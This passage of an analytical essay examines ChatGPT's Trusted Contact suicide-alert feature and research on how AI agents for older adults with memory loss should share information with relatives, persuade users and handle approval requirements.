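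Reiley told NPR that without ChatGPT, more of this distress would have spilled over into her daughter's relationships, and her daughter might still be alive. Nobody can test this claim, and Rottenberg, who was ashamed of her illness, might have hidden it just as well without a chatbot. It is clearer that her parents were nearby and willing to help but did not know the most important fact.

### How Trusted Contact works

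On 7 May 2026, OpenAI began offering Trusted Contact, a ChatGPT feature that can alert someone about an adult user. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) presents it as extending to adults the alerts that parents can receive about teenagers. Users choose whether to have a contact, and can name one other adult, such as a friend, relative or caregiver.

Suppose a 30-year-old woman chooses her brother as her trusted contact. In her settings, she enters his name, his email address and preferably his phone number, then ticks a consent box. ChatGPT sends him an invitation that explains the role and includes her name and email address. He doesn't need a ChatGPT account, but he has to accept within a week. If he declines or doesn't reply, she learns only that he can't be her contact, and ChatGPT encourages her to choose someone else. Once he has actively declined, she can't invite him again,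 according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*.

If he accepts, nothing more happens unless automated monitoring flags one of her conversations as a possible serious safety concern. ChatGPT then warns her that it may notify her brother, and suggests ways for her to start a conversation with him herself. OpenAI promises in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the main help page, that if she doesn't receive this warning, no human will review the conversation and her brother won't hear about it.

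Trained reviewers then read the conversation, and OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. If they also see a serious concern, her brother gets a short email, text or app notification. The sample notice says the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". It asks the contact to reach out and links to advice, but includes no details or transcript of the chat.

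OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* suggests that he find a private moment, listen before trying to solve anything and ask her plainly whether she is thinking about suicide. If he can't reach her, he can try someone else she trusts. If he thinks she is in immediate danger, he should call the emergency services. OpenAI stresses that he isn't responsible for keeping her safe.

A user can remove their trusted contact in settings at any time. According to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, the contact will then get a brief notice. A contact who wants to withdraw has to write to OpenAI's support staff, who may take up to a week to remove them.

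OpenAI's launch announcement describes conversations about "self-harm", but by August the help page referred to "suicide". The later wording seems to leave out people who injure themselves without wanting to die. The practice may not have changed, though. The sample notice already mentioned suicide when the technology site Tom's Guide printed it in *ChatGPT adds 'Trusted Contacts' for an extra layer of safety*, and an OpenAI spokesperson still used "self-harm" with NPR in August. OpenAI should settle on one description, because users can't agree in advance to an alert without knowing what triggers it.

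### What the user agrees to

Trusted Contact has the user's endorsement more clearly than any arrangement discussed so far. A parent can impose settings on a teenager, and a court can appoint a guardian against an adult's will, but here the account holder is the person being helped, and she chooses the contact. Like the man who asked his assistant to keep him going to his swimming class, she is asking in a calm moment for help with a mood that may come later. Her brother receives information but no power to make decisions for her.

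However, her consent may cover less than she expects. OpenAI decides what counts as a serious safety concern, and she can't change that threshold. She also can't attach instructions to the notice, such as "ring me, but don't come round". She may expect a phone call when she ticks the box, but her brother is advised to call the emergency services if he thinks she is in immediate danger. Calling them may well be right, but some people fear the consequences more than the alert itself. In a survey described below, one participant was afraid to tell a professional the truth because a hospital admission would leave nobody to watch a husband with Alzheimer's disease.

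OpenAI recommends that users talk to their chosen contact first and say what sort of check-in would suit them. A user who chooses her brother can then agree with him on who would look after her children or which friend to call next, so the conversation does more than the consent box to secure her endorsement of the arrangement. OpenAI could also let her write a short message in advance, to be sent to him with any notice, and ask her once a year whether he is still the right person, since they may have fallen out.

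### Ulysses contracts and brokers' trusted contacts

Psychiatry has a stronger form of advance consent. In a Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, a person with an illness such as bipolar disorder asks clinicians to treat or admit her during a future episode even if she then refuses. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells the crew to ignore any later order to release him. Such a directive isn't always legally binding. Washington State lets people choose, when they write one, whether they can revoke it while they lack capacity.

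Tania Gergel and colleagues, in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), analysed comments from 565 people in Britain who reported having bipolar disorder, and 82% favoured self-binding directives. Most supporters said this was because their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill.

Brokers in the United States use something closer to OpenAI's feature, also called a trusted contact. Since 2018 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers, has required firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact from each individual customer. Customers can decline and still open an account. A firm can speak to the contact about possible financial exploitation or the customer's health. It can also temporarily hold a payment if it suspects that someone is exploiting an older customer, or a younger one whose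 impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests.

| | Who raises the subject | What can follow | What the person can do at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | Usually the user | The contact receives a short notice | Remove the contact |
| Ulysses contract | The patient, while well | Clinicians treat or admit her | Very little, if the contract is binding |
| Broker's trusted contact | The broker, who has to ask | The broker speaks to the contact and may hold a payment | Name someone else, but not lift the hold |

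Users should be able to cancel Trusted Contact immediately by default. A Ulysses contract relies on someone who can examine the patient and judge that she has lost capacity. OpenAI's reviewers have only a conversation to read, and many people who are thinking about suicide can still decide whom to tell. But a user who removes her brother at two in the morning may be undoing the protection she wanted when she was well, so OpenAI could offer a delay of a day or so to those who ask for one beforehand, modeled on Washington's directives. This optional delay wouldn't need the safeguards of a binding psychiatric directive, because a mistaken phone call from a brother is much easier to put right than a mistaken hospital admission.

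OpenAI could copy the brokers more directly by asking every user to name a trusted contact. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), Rhitu Chatterjee asked colleagues and other users about the feature, and none had seen ChatGPT mention it. A producer then opened a new account, and the sign-up didn't mention it either. When she asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, ChatGPT said she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature wasn't yet available by voice, and that in typed conversations ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone in distress.

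That is a bad time to start, because the user has to choose a person, explain the request and wait for an acceptance that can take a week. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Asking at sign-up, with an easy way to skip the question, would also make nominating someone feel more like giving a doctor's receptionist an emergency contact than making a confession.

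### People who have nobody to name

Some of the people at greatest risk may never name a trusted contact. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein et al., 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. About half had thought about suicide or wished they were dead in the past year. When asked why they turned to AI instead of a person, 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, and 62% said they didn't want to burden or worry anyone.

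So at least 22% were worried about being a burden but didn't say they lacked someone to trust. These people could probably fill in the form, but they would have to tell a friend that they may need help one day, and they use AI to avoid that conversation. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide believe others would be better off without them. She doubted that a chatbot could get them past that belief. A refusal could strengthen it, and Wilcox warned that an invitation the contact doesn't accept may add to the user's distress.

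The psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues ran focus groups with people in support groups for suicidal thoughts, many of whom occasionally use chatbots. Participants said it would help to set up a trusted contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But they had already found other people to confide in, and someone who has never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may feel differently.

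Varadarajan and colleagues also found that participants whose chatbots suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of reporting that they had contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting anybody. The participants were recalling a year of conversations, and those with good friends may have received, or remembered, more suggestions to call them. But if the suggestion itself has an effect, the most useful part of Trusted Contact may be when ChatGPT offers the user a way to start the conversation herself. ChatGPT can also do that for people who haven't enrolled, and it can help them write the first message.

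Thirty-three participants (about 16%) said AI was their only support, and 70% of them had thought about suicide or wished they were dead in the past year. A feature that depends on a friend can't help them. Wilcox would like a trained person to be able to join the conversation, but some people oppose that too. When participants ranked six possible responses to a suicidal message, 22% put an immediate connection to a human first and 25% put it last.

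### When the contact is the source of danger

A user's trusted contact may be someone who hurts her. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child safety experts judge chatbots, cites Trusted Contact and warns that a guardian who monitors a user could be the one harming them. The feature is for adults, but the warning applies to them too. A husband who exercises coercive control can insist that his wife name him, and she then consents only because she is afraid to refuse.

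OpenAI never shows him her conversations, and the warning gives her a chance to get away from him before a notice arrives, or at least to think about what she will say. Removing him from the account is riskier because OpenAI tells him, much as it would tell Amara's father if she unlinked her account from his. OpenAI gives removed contacts an innocent explanation, that they may not have met the age requirement, but a suspicious husband is unlikely to believe it.

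OpenAI could let users choose whether to notify a contact they remove. A caring sister who isn't notified might go on believing she would hear if anything were wrong. This seems a smaller danger than telling a violent man that his wife no longer trusts him. OpenAI could reduce it by occasionally reminding every contact that hearing nothing doesn't mean the user is safe.

The brokers' rules include an exception for the same problem. A firm that puts a hold on a payment must tell the trusted contact within two business days, unless it can't reach that person or reasonably believes the contact is involved in the exploitation. OpenAI's help pages describe no similar exception, although its reviewers could hold back a notice about a frightened wife for the same reasons they could hold back an alert to Amara's father.

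### Whether alerts stop people from confiding

Adults, like teenagers, may tell ChatGPT less if they expect it to report them. When the feature launched, the Indian broadcaster NDTV asked whether people would censor themselves with the one listener they felt safe talking to. Samir Parikh, a psychiatrist it interviewed, said that a therapist knows when and how to involve someone else, and ideally does so with the patient's consent. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer on how chatbots respond to suicide risk, notes that people expect privacy when they disclose suicidal thoughts, but preventing suicide often requires someone to share information.

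Trusted Contact avoids the worst version of this problem because enrolment is optional. An adult who dislikes the feature can leave it off and write as freely as before. As Wilcox pointed out, an enrolled user can also open a second account with no contact. This makes the feature easy to evade, but it also means she can still write without her brother being alerted.

The warning could still affect what users say in later conversations. Someone who has seen it once knows roughly which words triggered it, and 21% of participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues said they used AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. Participants at higher risk were also less keen on escalation. The researchers scored how much each person preferred crisis resources or a handover to a human over further conversation, with zero meaning no preference. The average was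 1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among people who had had them and 0.07 among people with two or more markers of risk. The survey compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show that anyone's preference changes as a crisis approaches, but it does suggest that users who enrol while well may not feel the same way later.

Reiley might welcome some self-censorship if it led people to confide in their families instead. But a person who stops confiding in ChatGPT may confide in nobody, and no study has established which happens more often. OpenAI would make this problem worse by hiding the alerts. A user who learned from her brother's phone call that strangers had read her conversation would have good reason never to trust an assistant again. Warning her in advance may make her less candid, but it allows her to give informed consent.

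### Uptake, accuracy and outcomes

OpenAI has published no figures on how many people have a trusted contact, how many notices it has sent or how often they were right. It told NPR in August 2026 that it had seen "good adoption", but NPR reported no numbers then or in September. OpenAI aims to complete its review within an hour but hasn't disclosed how often it does. No published study has tested whether the notices lead to conversations or prevent deaths. The Youth AI Safety Institute found long delays and many missing alerts when it tested alerts to parents on teenagers' accounts, but the adult system may perform better or worse.

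Because few users have suicidal conversations, even a small error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR calculated that this would be more than 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users. As a hypothetical example, if a million people enrolled and the same share applied to them, 1,500 would be at risk in a given week. If the software flagged 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would produce 1,350 correct flags and nearly 10,000 false ones.

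Human reviewers could catch most of the mistakes before a relative heard about them. But ChatGPT warns the user before the review, so in this example almost 10,000 people who were in no danger would still be told that it might contact someone about them. A novelist working on a sad chapter may ignore the warning, but someone who had finally begun to describe an ordinary bad week may close the app. OpenAI would not count this as a false alarm, because no notice went out.

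OpenAI could therefore publish the number of warnings as well as notices, and the share of users who remove their contact soon after a warning. A few weeks after a notice, it could also ask users whether they were glad their contact was told and whether they want to keep the same person. The survey would miss users who had died, and those who resented the notice might not reply. But OpenAI would learn whether people who had agreed to notices in advance still endorsed them after one was sent.

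## Older people with memory loss: whom an AI agent should answer to

Trusted Contact sends a relative one short notice in a crisis, but memory loss usually develops over years, and a worried son may want weekly updates on how his mother is coping. She may rely on an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as answer questions, to order her groceries, book her appointments and remind her to take her pills. The agent would then have a detailed record of how well she copes, so her son would have good reason to ask it.

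Many people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that goes beyond normal ageing but falls short of dementia, still run most of their own lives. *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (Chang, Reig and colleagues, 2025) cites figures suggesting that about a third of people with the condition develop dementia within five years. The same AI agent may therefore serve a woman while she makes all her own decisions and still be serving her when other people make most of them.

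### Storyboards about a bot in the family

Chang and colleagues studied what older people and their families would accept from such a system. In a method called speed dating, they showed participants a quick series of storyboards, short picture stories about technology that may not exist yet, and discussed each in turn. Nobody in the study used an actual system. In one story, Pat, who has memory problems, tells her son that she has stopped at a green light only once. A bot in the car then mentions that she also veered onto the shoulder and almost missed a stop sign last week. In another, a bot tells a daughter that her parent hasn't bathed for days. After each story, a researcher asked whether the problem was real and whether the bot should have stepped in. The stories used the word "bot" because people with memory problems had reacted badly to "AI" and "agent" in early trials.

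The researchers recruited 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy, and 9 pairs made up of an older adult with memory problems and a family caregiver. Most came from senior centres in low-income areas. The healthy participants each saw about six stories about healthy characters, while the pairs saw three or four about characters with memory problems. The two groups were therefore judging somewhat different situations.

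Healthy participants mostly wanted a bot that stayed in the background and did only what they told it. Some feared that accepting one would bring dementia closer, and others couldn't imagine needing one. A 71-year-old man said of unpaid bills, "You could forget sometimes, but I don't forget".

People with memory problems wanted the bot to do much more. A woman of 70 imagined it giving her lawyer, financial adviser and doctors the information they would need once she could no longer speak for herself. She thought people should write the bot into their legal papers while they still had capacity, as they do with a will. The researchers infer that participants feared whoever decided for them might not know or might ignore their wishes.

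A healthy woman of 73 described a friend with memory problems whose son and lawyer had changed her will without asking her. The friend didn't dare find another lawyer for fear that her son would stop loving her. The woman reasoned that if an AI agent objected instead, the children couldn't accuse a boyfriend of scheming, and the son could be angry with the machine rather than with his mother. That might work once or twice, but a son who knows that his mother told the AI agent what to defend will also know that the objection is hers.

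An outsider can help families too. Another participant's mother-in-law, aged 92, had knocked about four side mirrors off her car, and her children said nothing. She stopped driving only when a mechanic told her he couldn't pass the car at its inspection. The participant thought an AI agent could do what the mechanic did, because her mother-in-law would find it less embarrassing to give way to something "like a stranger".

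Caregivers wanted to control the AI agent because they felt responsible for whatever happened. A 20-year-old who looked after his mother was happy to discuss decisions with it but wanted the final say. But a 65-year-old husband thought a sufficiently intelligent bot should take part in decisions. Caregivers also wanted to choose who the agent told about their relative's decline, partly to protect the relative's dignity, and they worried that constant alerts would overwhelm them.

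An AI agent that represents a mother with memory loss will sometimes have to oppose her son, and Chang and colleagues leave open what it should do when both want to direct it. Their evidence may also understate the conflict, because each older adult with memory problems discussed the stories alongside their caregiver, and a woman who wanted protection from her husband was unlikely to say so in front of him. Nine pairs from one country can't show how common either wish is, and people may feel differently about a real machine in their home than about one in a story.

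### Affiliation and how it might shift

The same research group had already studied affiliation, its term for whom an AI agent works for or appears to. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed storyboards to 38 people: 18 healthy older adults, 10 in the early stages of decline and 10 caregivers. In one story an AI agent goes with an older woman to an appointment, and her son later asks it what happened.

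In the study reported in *Dynamic Agent Affiliation* (2024), participants saw the AI agent as working for the older person at first, then gradually more for the caregivers as the person's decline progressed. They also expected it to start making decisions the way the caregivers would. People in decline accepted a loss of privacy in return for safety and a lighter load on their families. Those without children pictured a closer relationship with the agent and were more willing to hand control directly to it.

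It is hard to see how an AI agent could both work increasingly for the caregiver, as people expected in 2024, and be the older person's advocate, as they hoped in 2025. Part of the difficulty is that "working for" someone can mean following their instructions, reporting to them or protecting their interests. A home nurse can take instructions from a daughter and report to her every evening while still working for the mother's good. Similarly, a daughter could take over the shopping list when her mother can no longer manage it, without receiving a record of what her mother tells the AI agent on sleepless nights.

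The duty to protect the mother's interests shouldn't shift. London, Razin and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults*, argue that anyone who helps with sensitive parts of a person's life takes on a fiduciary's duty to put that person's interests ahead of their own. The argument mainly concerns companies that would like to sell what their assistants learn, but it also applies to a son who helps his mother and expects to inherit her house.

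A gradual shift of control from mother to son also fits badly with capacity law, under which capacity is assessed separately for each decision. Control could instead pass to him one task at a time, when she agrees or when he has legal authority, and the AI agent should tell her each time. If she is likely to forget that he can see her appointments, for example, the agent can remind her whenever she adds one.

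Caregivers may not be able to take over for long. In the 2025 study, five of the nine caregivers said they had memory problems themselves. One was an 80-year-old woman caring for her 83-year-old husband. An AI agent that switched from reporting to him to reporting to her might soon have to report to someone else.

### What older people already keep from their relatives

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Lee, Deshields and colleagues, 2025) describes what people do now, whereas storyboards show what people think they would want. The researchers deliberately didn't ask participants to imagine AI agents. They interviewed ten low-income older adults, aged 64 to 86, each with a friend, neighbour or relative who helped them. All ten older adults reported cognitive decline beyond normal ageing, though none had a dementia diagnosis. Each pair gave three interviews about a week apart. The first lasted about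 90 minutes and took place in one of their homes, where the researchers asked who did what and photographed calendars and notebooks. The second covered whether the week's plans had worked out, and the third followed up on whatever had emerged.

The oldest participant, a woman of 86, used a power wheelchair and had a catheter, so she couldn't dress without help. Her next-door neighbour came in each morning to help her put on her pants, and a couple of other friends also helped. She kept her front door unlocked so they could get in, and she worked to keep this from her son.

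One reason was that her son worked full time and had three children of about college age. She also wanted to be independent of him for as long as she could. He sometimes got cross that she didn't call more often, and would tell her that he could have done a job more easily. She and her neighbours helped each other. She minded one neighbour's grand-nephew, and she sat with a friend's husband, who had a health condition, while the friend went out. This let her think of herself as a good neighbour, whereas relying on her son might have made her feel like a patient.

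Other participants similarly limited what they told others. A neighbour who drove someone to an appointment typically learned the time and the destination but not the reason for the visit. Caregivers kept secrets too. One man of 64 proudly showed the researchers his phone alarms and calendar entries while his wife, sitting opposite, mouthed "no". She later whispered that he often missed essential things, which she quietly dealt with so that he could keep running the household.

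These arrangements worked, but the participants had many other problems at home. In one living room, belongings were piled waist-high, and the 83-year-old who lived there had to push a couch aside and squeeze through a gap to fetch a drink. Many participants no longer cooked and often skipped meals. Many also put off bathing because they were afraid of falling, and often cancelled appointments when a ride fell through or they felt tired. Lee and colleagues think people gave up these tasks to spare their caregivers and to keep looking independent, but that this made them more likely to have to leave home, which a single fall might force them to do.

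The researchers partly inferred the motive. Small rooms and stiff joints explain some of the clutter, and the participants said they were satisfied. But the danger was visible, and none of the caregivers mentioned it, perhaps out of tact or because they saw the place almost every day and no longer noticed.

Neighbours met the 86-year-old woman's hidden need every morning, but nobody was dealing with the clutter or the missed appointments. A son has a much stronger claim to hear about unmet needs like these, because his mother may be hurt if nobody acts, though he may care just as much about a need that others are meeting. How he would feel is largely a guess, since only one of the ten caregivers in the study was an adult child and the researchers didn't interview this woman's son.

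### What an AI agent could tell her son

Suppose she has an AI agent on her own account. It arranges her neighbours' visits and orders her groceries, and her son can send it messages. One evening he asks it how his mother is managing. The agent has a record of who dresses her and of the unlocked door. Suppose also that boxes have begun to narrow her hallway, which matters a good deal because she uses a wheelchair, and that she has just cancelled two doctor's appointments.

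| Response | What the son learns | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Everything on record | She stops confiding in the AI agent or turns her neighbours away |
| Silence | Nothing | The hallway gets worse and nobody acts |
| A threshold she set earlier | Whatever she chose in advance | She set it too high, or it misses a slow decline |
| Asking her first | Whatever she agrees to now | She is confused, or refuses every time |

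There are stronger reasons to tell her son everything than she might think. He could fit a key safe, so that she could lock her door and the neighbours could still get in. He already complains that she doesn't call him, so he may be less reluctant to help than she believes. But she would learn from his next phone call that the AI agent had told him about her catheter, and she might never trust it with anything again. The record also contains other people's secrets, such as the health of the husband she sits with.

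If the AI agent withholds information from the son, it can tell him that his mother prefers to talk about her care herself. It would have to say this every time, because if it shared news only in good weeks, he would soon learn that this answer meant a bad one. It also shouldn't tell him that she's fine, or that she is up and dressed by eight every morning, which is true but would lead him to believe that she dresses herself. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) quotes an older person from an earlier study who wanted such systems to "tell whoever that I'm a happy person". An AI agent can pass that on if the person says it and means it, but not as a substitute for news about a blocked hallway.

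The third response resembles Trusted Contact, except that she chooses the trigger. While she is well, she might decide that her son should be told if she falls or misses two medical appointments in a row. A 69-year-old man with memory problems similarly told Chang and colleagues that if he began making such mistakes often, "my children need to know."

Thresholds are easy to get wrong, though. People who insist that they don't forget things will set them too high, and standard ones may not suit the person. This woman told the researchers that she didn't eat at set times, so an alert for every missed lunch would mostly report her normal habits. A hallway fills up one box at a time, so no single event would set off an alert, and it would be better to compare the hallway with how it looked three months earlier. She should be able to change a threshold whenever she likes, but the AI agent should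 remind her what she decided before and why. Otherwise she might cancel the message she had wanted her son to get, the day after a fall.

Asking her first gives the best evidence of what she approves of now. The AI agent can tell her son that it will pass on his question. It can then ask her about each matter separately, because she may not mind him knowing about the appointments even if she wants to keep the mornings private. She may decide to ring him herself, which is what he has been asking for. The weakness is that she can refuse every time, and if her son badgers her into agreeing, her agreement is poor evidence of what she wants.

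The AI agent should probably ask her first about ordinary questions, and use the threshold for the dangers she has named. If she is lying on the floor and can't get up, it should call for help without asking anyone first. If she can no longer understand what she would be agreeing to, her son's access should depend on whether he has legal authority to decide for her.

An AI agent could help the woman with the boxes before her son next messages. Lee and colleagues suggest that an agent could act as an "early noticer", gently pointing out neglected tasks before they become unmanageable. At first it could send a small request to a neighbour who can help at once, and only later a brief summary to family who live further away. Their participants already relied on what the researchers call piggybacking, adding a favour to an errand somebody is already running. If a friend is driving past the charity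 shop on Saturday, the agent could ask the woman whether she would like to send two of the boxes along. This would make the hallway safer without her son needing to be told.

However, the AI agent might need a camera to notice clutter. *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants* (Singh and Martin-Hammond, 2026) describes workshops in which an older participant liked that Amazon's Alexa could hear but not see, and wondered, "Am I dressed or whatever?" A woman who needs help with her clothes every morning might feel this even more strongly. She could instead photograph the hallway once a month, or let a neighbour do it.

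### Permissions that nobody spells out

London and colleagues consider a more complicated case, in which an assistant deals with relatives, doctors and friends on an older person's behalf. In their example, Ann, a woman in her seventies, lets her assistant share medical information with her daughter but not with other relatives. Shortly before an appointment, Ann becomes less mobile, and her daughter can't take her. The question is how much the assistant may tell Ann's other relatives to get their help.

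The paper leaves the question open, but some older people in Pittsburgh and elsewhere have a workable answer. They tell their drivers only a time and a destination. If Ann's nephew is driving her, he needs to know that she has to be downtown at ten and will want help on the steps, but not which specialist she is seeing. If he says he can't come unless it's important, the assistant can ask Ann whether it may tell him more.

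London and colleagues add a harder example. Ann has told the assistant not to reveal that she recently smoked a cigarette, and it is helping with her visit to the doctor. It should keep her secret, since a competent patient can decide what to tell her doctor. But it can explain to her beforehand why the doctor might need to know, and it shouldn't fill in a form saying that she doesn't smoke.

Ann's ban is explicit, but most people never draw up such a list, so an assistant would have to work out what they want from passing remarks. In the paper's main example, Ann's doctor has urged her over several visits to see a dietitian. When the doctor brings up sweets again, Ann replies, "If you think it will help, what do I have to lose?" The doctor correctly takes this as agreement. An assistant that recorded only what was literally said might book the eye specialist, whom they discussed openly,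 and miss the dietitian. The paper calls this a lack of moral discernment, meaning a failure to register something morally important.

Today's models would probably understand Ann's reply if they had the earlier conversations, but they may not have them. A mother who says her son has enough on his plate could be making an idle comment or asking someone to keep something from him, depending on what she told a neighbour last year.

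Checking with her doesn't fully solve the problem. As London and colleagues point out, an assistant that misses the significance of an event is unlikely to detect its mistake, and so is unlikely to ask her about it. If it asks about everything to be safe, using it becomes more work than doing without it, especially for someone whose concentration is failing. What it does without asking therefore matters a lot. Keeping health and personal care private by default seems right, because the assistant can share information later but can't take it back. Relatives will sometimes miss information they needed, which is a reason to settle the thresholds for sharing early.

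The paper covers only older people who buy and run the assistant themselves, not those whose children or caregivers install it. When a son installs it for his mother, he may be the account holder while she is the person it serves. Paying for the device would give him a say in what it costs, but it wouldn't entitle him to involve himself in private medical matters such as her catheter.

### Persuading someone to accept help

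Caregivers may want an assistant to change an older person's mind as well as report on her. Singh and Martin-Hammond ran eight workshops between January and April 2024, four with a group of three older adults and four with a group of six caregivers. Participants described their experience of care, designed voice assistants that might help, and then criticised their own designs on ethical grounds. The caregivers ranked persuading older adults to accept help among their top priorities, but the older adults did not.

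The group broadly agreed that an assistant that imitated other people's voices might sometimes help to persuade or comfort people. One caregiver imagined the actor Harrison Ford telling people that it's OK to wear an adult diaper. Another caregiver, who was an older adult, thought this unnecessary because with age "a diaper is a diaper".

Persuasion isn't wrong in itself, and a daughter who argues with her mother about diapers may be doing her a kindness. But an imitated voice can work because the listener is mistaken about who is speaking, and she can't endorse an influence she doesn't know about. Even if someone explains the imitation to her, a listener with memory loss may forget the explanation within an hour. Another suggestion from the workshops, a bedtime reading in the caregiver's voice, seems much less troubling if the older person has asked for it, since it isn't meant to get her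 to agree to anything.

A different caregiver had an idea that could suit both sides. Her mornings with her mother had turned into a list of demands, and she wanted her mother to leave those requests with the assistant instead. They could then begin the day with "Hello, good morning. I love you," and the daughter could check the list afterwards. The assistant would pass on the mother's requests in her own words to a person she had chosen, and it would take over less of their relationship.

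The workshops had nine participants, all of whom used voice assistants or were interested in using them, so the results can't show how many families would agree. Four of the six caregivers also considered themselves older adults, so the two groups overlapped. The disagreements about control are still informative. Caregivers suggested that the assistant should respond only to registered voices, which would keep strangers out but give a lot of power to whoever managed the list of voices. Singh and Martin-Hammond recommend letting users control what the assistant shares with caregivers.

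One older participant wanted a "kill switch" in case the assistant went too far. But a woman with memory loss who turns the assistant off on a bad morning may forget that it also reminds her to take her pills. The assistant can tell her what will stop and offer to ask a neighbour to check on her, but then it should switch off. If it waited for her son's permission, she would lose the control the participant wanted.

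## Assistants that require a relative's approval

Some health apps already make an older person wait for a relative's permission before changing a setting. Yibo Meng, Jingruo Chen and colleagues describe such restrictions in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, a study of 45 people aged 60 or over with diagnosed cognitive impairment. Clinical assessments classed the impairment as mild in 22 of them, moderate in 12 and severe in 11. These participants had used real products, unlike people who respond to storyboards. About half had asked a medical chatbot for information, 28 had used health-management apps, 15 had done mental exercises with a conversational program and 12 had talked to a chatbot for company.

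The researchers interviewed 31 of the 45 directly, for 35 to 55 minutes each. For the other 14, including everyone with severe impairment, they interviewed a doctor or relative.

### Five mechanisms

Meng and colleagues sort what the systems did into five mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What one participant described |
|---|---|
| AI capability constraint | An assistant listed possible causes of a man's dizziness and told him to contact a doctor |
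| Human oversight embedding | An app refused to change a reminder without a relative |
| Cognitive engagement maintenance | An app helped a man find his medicine by asking which drawer he had opened the day before |
| Human–AI relationship regulation | A chatbot broke off a conversation and told a man to do something else |
| Risk transparency and control | A notice about recording made a man more careful about what he said |

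Human oversight is meant to involve another person before the user acts on the system's output. The mildest form is a suggestion, which the user can ignore, to contact a doctor or show the answer to family. Some health apps go further and send abnormal readings directly to a caregiver, which raises the question of what an AI agent should tell relatives. Others have an approval gate, which gives another person a veto because the user can't proceed until that person agrees.

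### Restrictions on people with mild impairment

A 60-year-old man wanted to change the time of a reminder and thought he could press the button himself, but the app required family confirmation and a scan of a second person's face. He tried to make the change anyway and couldn't. Meng and colleagues count this requirement as a form of accessibility because it let him continue under conditions that the system treated as safer. However, he mentions no difficulty with the reminder itself, so the requirement may have been the only obstacle.

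The face scan shows who was in front of the camera, but not whether that person understood the change, had any legal authority or asked the man what he wanted. If he lives alone and the scan has to be done on his phone, he can't move a reminder by half an hour until someone visits.

An assistant told a 70-year-old man to show its answer to his daughter and not to decide by himself. He gave her his phone, "and after she read it, she told me what to do". Meng and colleagues describe the advice as usable only once she had approved it, but nothing in his account suggests the assistant would have stopped him from acting alone. He may well have been glad of her help. The wording still matters because it presented the decision to both of them as no longer his. If the assistant had suggested going through the answer with someone he trusted, his daughter could more easily have acted as a supporter,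 explaining it and leaving him to choose.

A 71-year-old woman's son configured some of her settings, and he checks what she can turn on. This may give him more power than a veto over single decisions, because she would know about a request he refused but may never hear about an option he switched off in advance. It is unclear from her account whether she asked him to do this, and many people with no impairment have their children set up a new phone. It would be easier to call this help if she could see his choices and reverse them.

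A 67-year-old man with mild impairment resented having to consult his family about things he could decide himself. He objected that everything seemed to need someone else's approval: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." He could accept caution from a machine, though, and had trusted a medical assistant more because it wouldn't tell him what was causing his dizziness.

Small restrictions also add up. A 66-year-old woman complained that tasks she used to do alone now took many steps and forced her to involve other people. She called the accessibility features themselves "big barriers".

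### Why complaints fade as impairment gets worse

Meng and colleagues found conflicts between safety and autonomy in the accounts of almost all participants with mild impairment and many of those with moderate impairment. Such conflicts were almost absent in the severe cases. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean the systems suit people with severe impairment better.

They offer several explanations. People with more serious impairment used the systems less often and wanted less from them, perhaps just a reminder or the next step in a task. Caregivers had also taken over much of the work. "We basically click for him, and he just follows," one relative explained. A man in this position won't complain that comparing options is tiring, because he no longer does it, but he has also lost his part in the decision. Other people may have got used to the restrictions, or lost the ability to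 recognise them and object.

The study can't separate these explanations, and its method suggests another. As a sensible precaution, the researchers drew conclusions about feelings only from the 31 direct interviews and removed or qualified caregivers' claims about a patient's inner life. But nobody with severe impairment gave an interview, so nobody in that group could tell the researchers that needing a relative's approval felt humiliating. Caregivers could report only visible signs of protest, such as a patient pushing the phone away.

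The caregivers' positions also affected what they noticed. The method description gives seven doctors and seven relatives, but the participant list shows six doctors and eight relatives. According to that list, doctors described five of the 11 severe cases, and they saw their patients mainly in clinical settings. A doctor may never see a man argue with an app at home. His wife might, but she may also be the person whose approval the app requires, and neither she nor the doctor can be certain what he felt.

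A 69-year-old man with moderate impairment compared his past and present reactions to short answers. He said that when he was less ill, such limited information would have made him quite angry. Now he could feel himself slowing down, and it was "just right for me". His remark suggests that some people stop objecting because their needs have changed, though it doesn't show that anyone comes to welcome a face scan. A relative said that a 67-year-old woman with severe impairment "just does whatever she's told", which could mean that she is content or that she has given up.

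The study therefore gives much stronger evidence that gates can burden people with mild impairment than that they help people with severe impairment. A benefit for people with severe impairment is plausible, since someone who can't understand a warning may need another person to act on it. But the evidence for it comes from caregivers' reports, and the researchers didn't measure how many mistakes the gates prevented.

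### Preventing harm and keeping someone accountable

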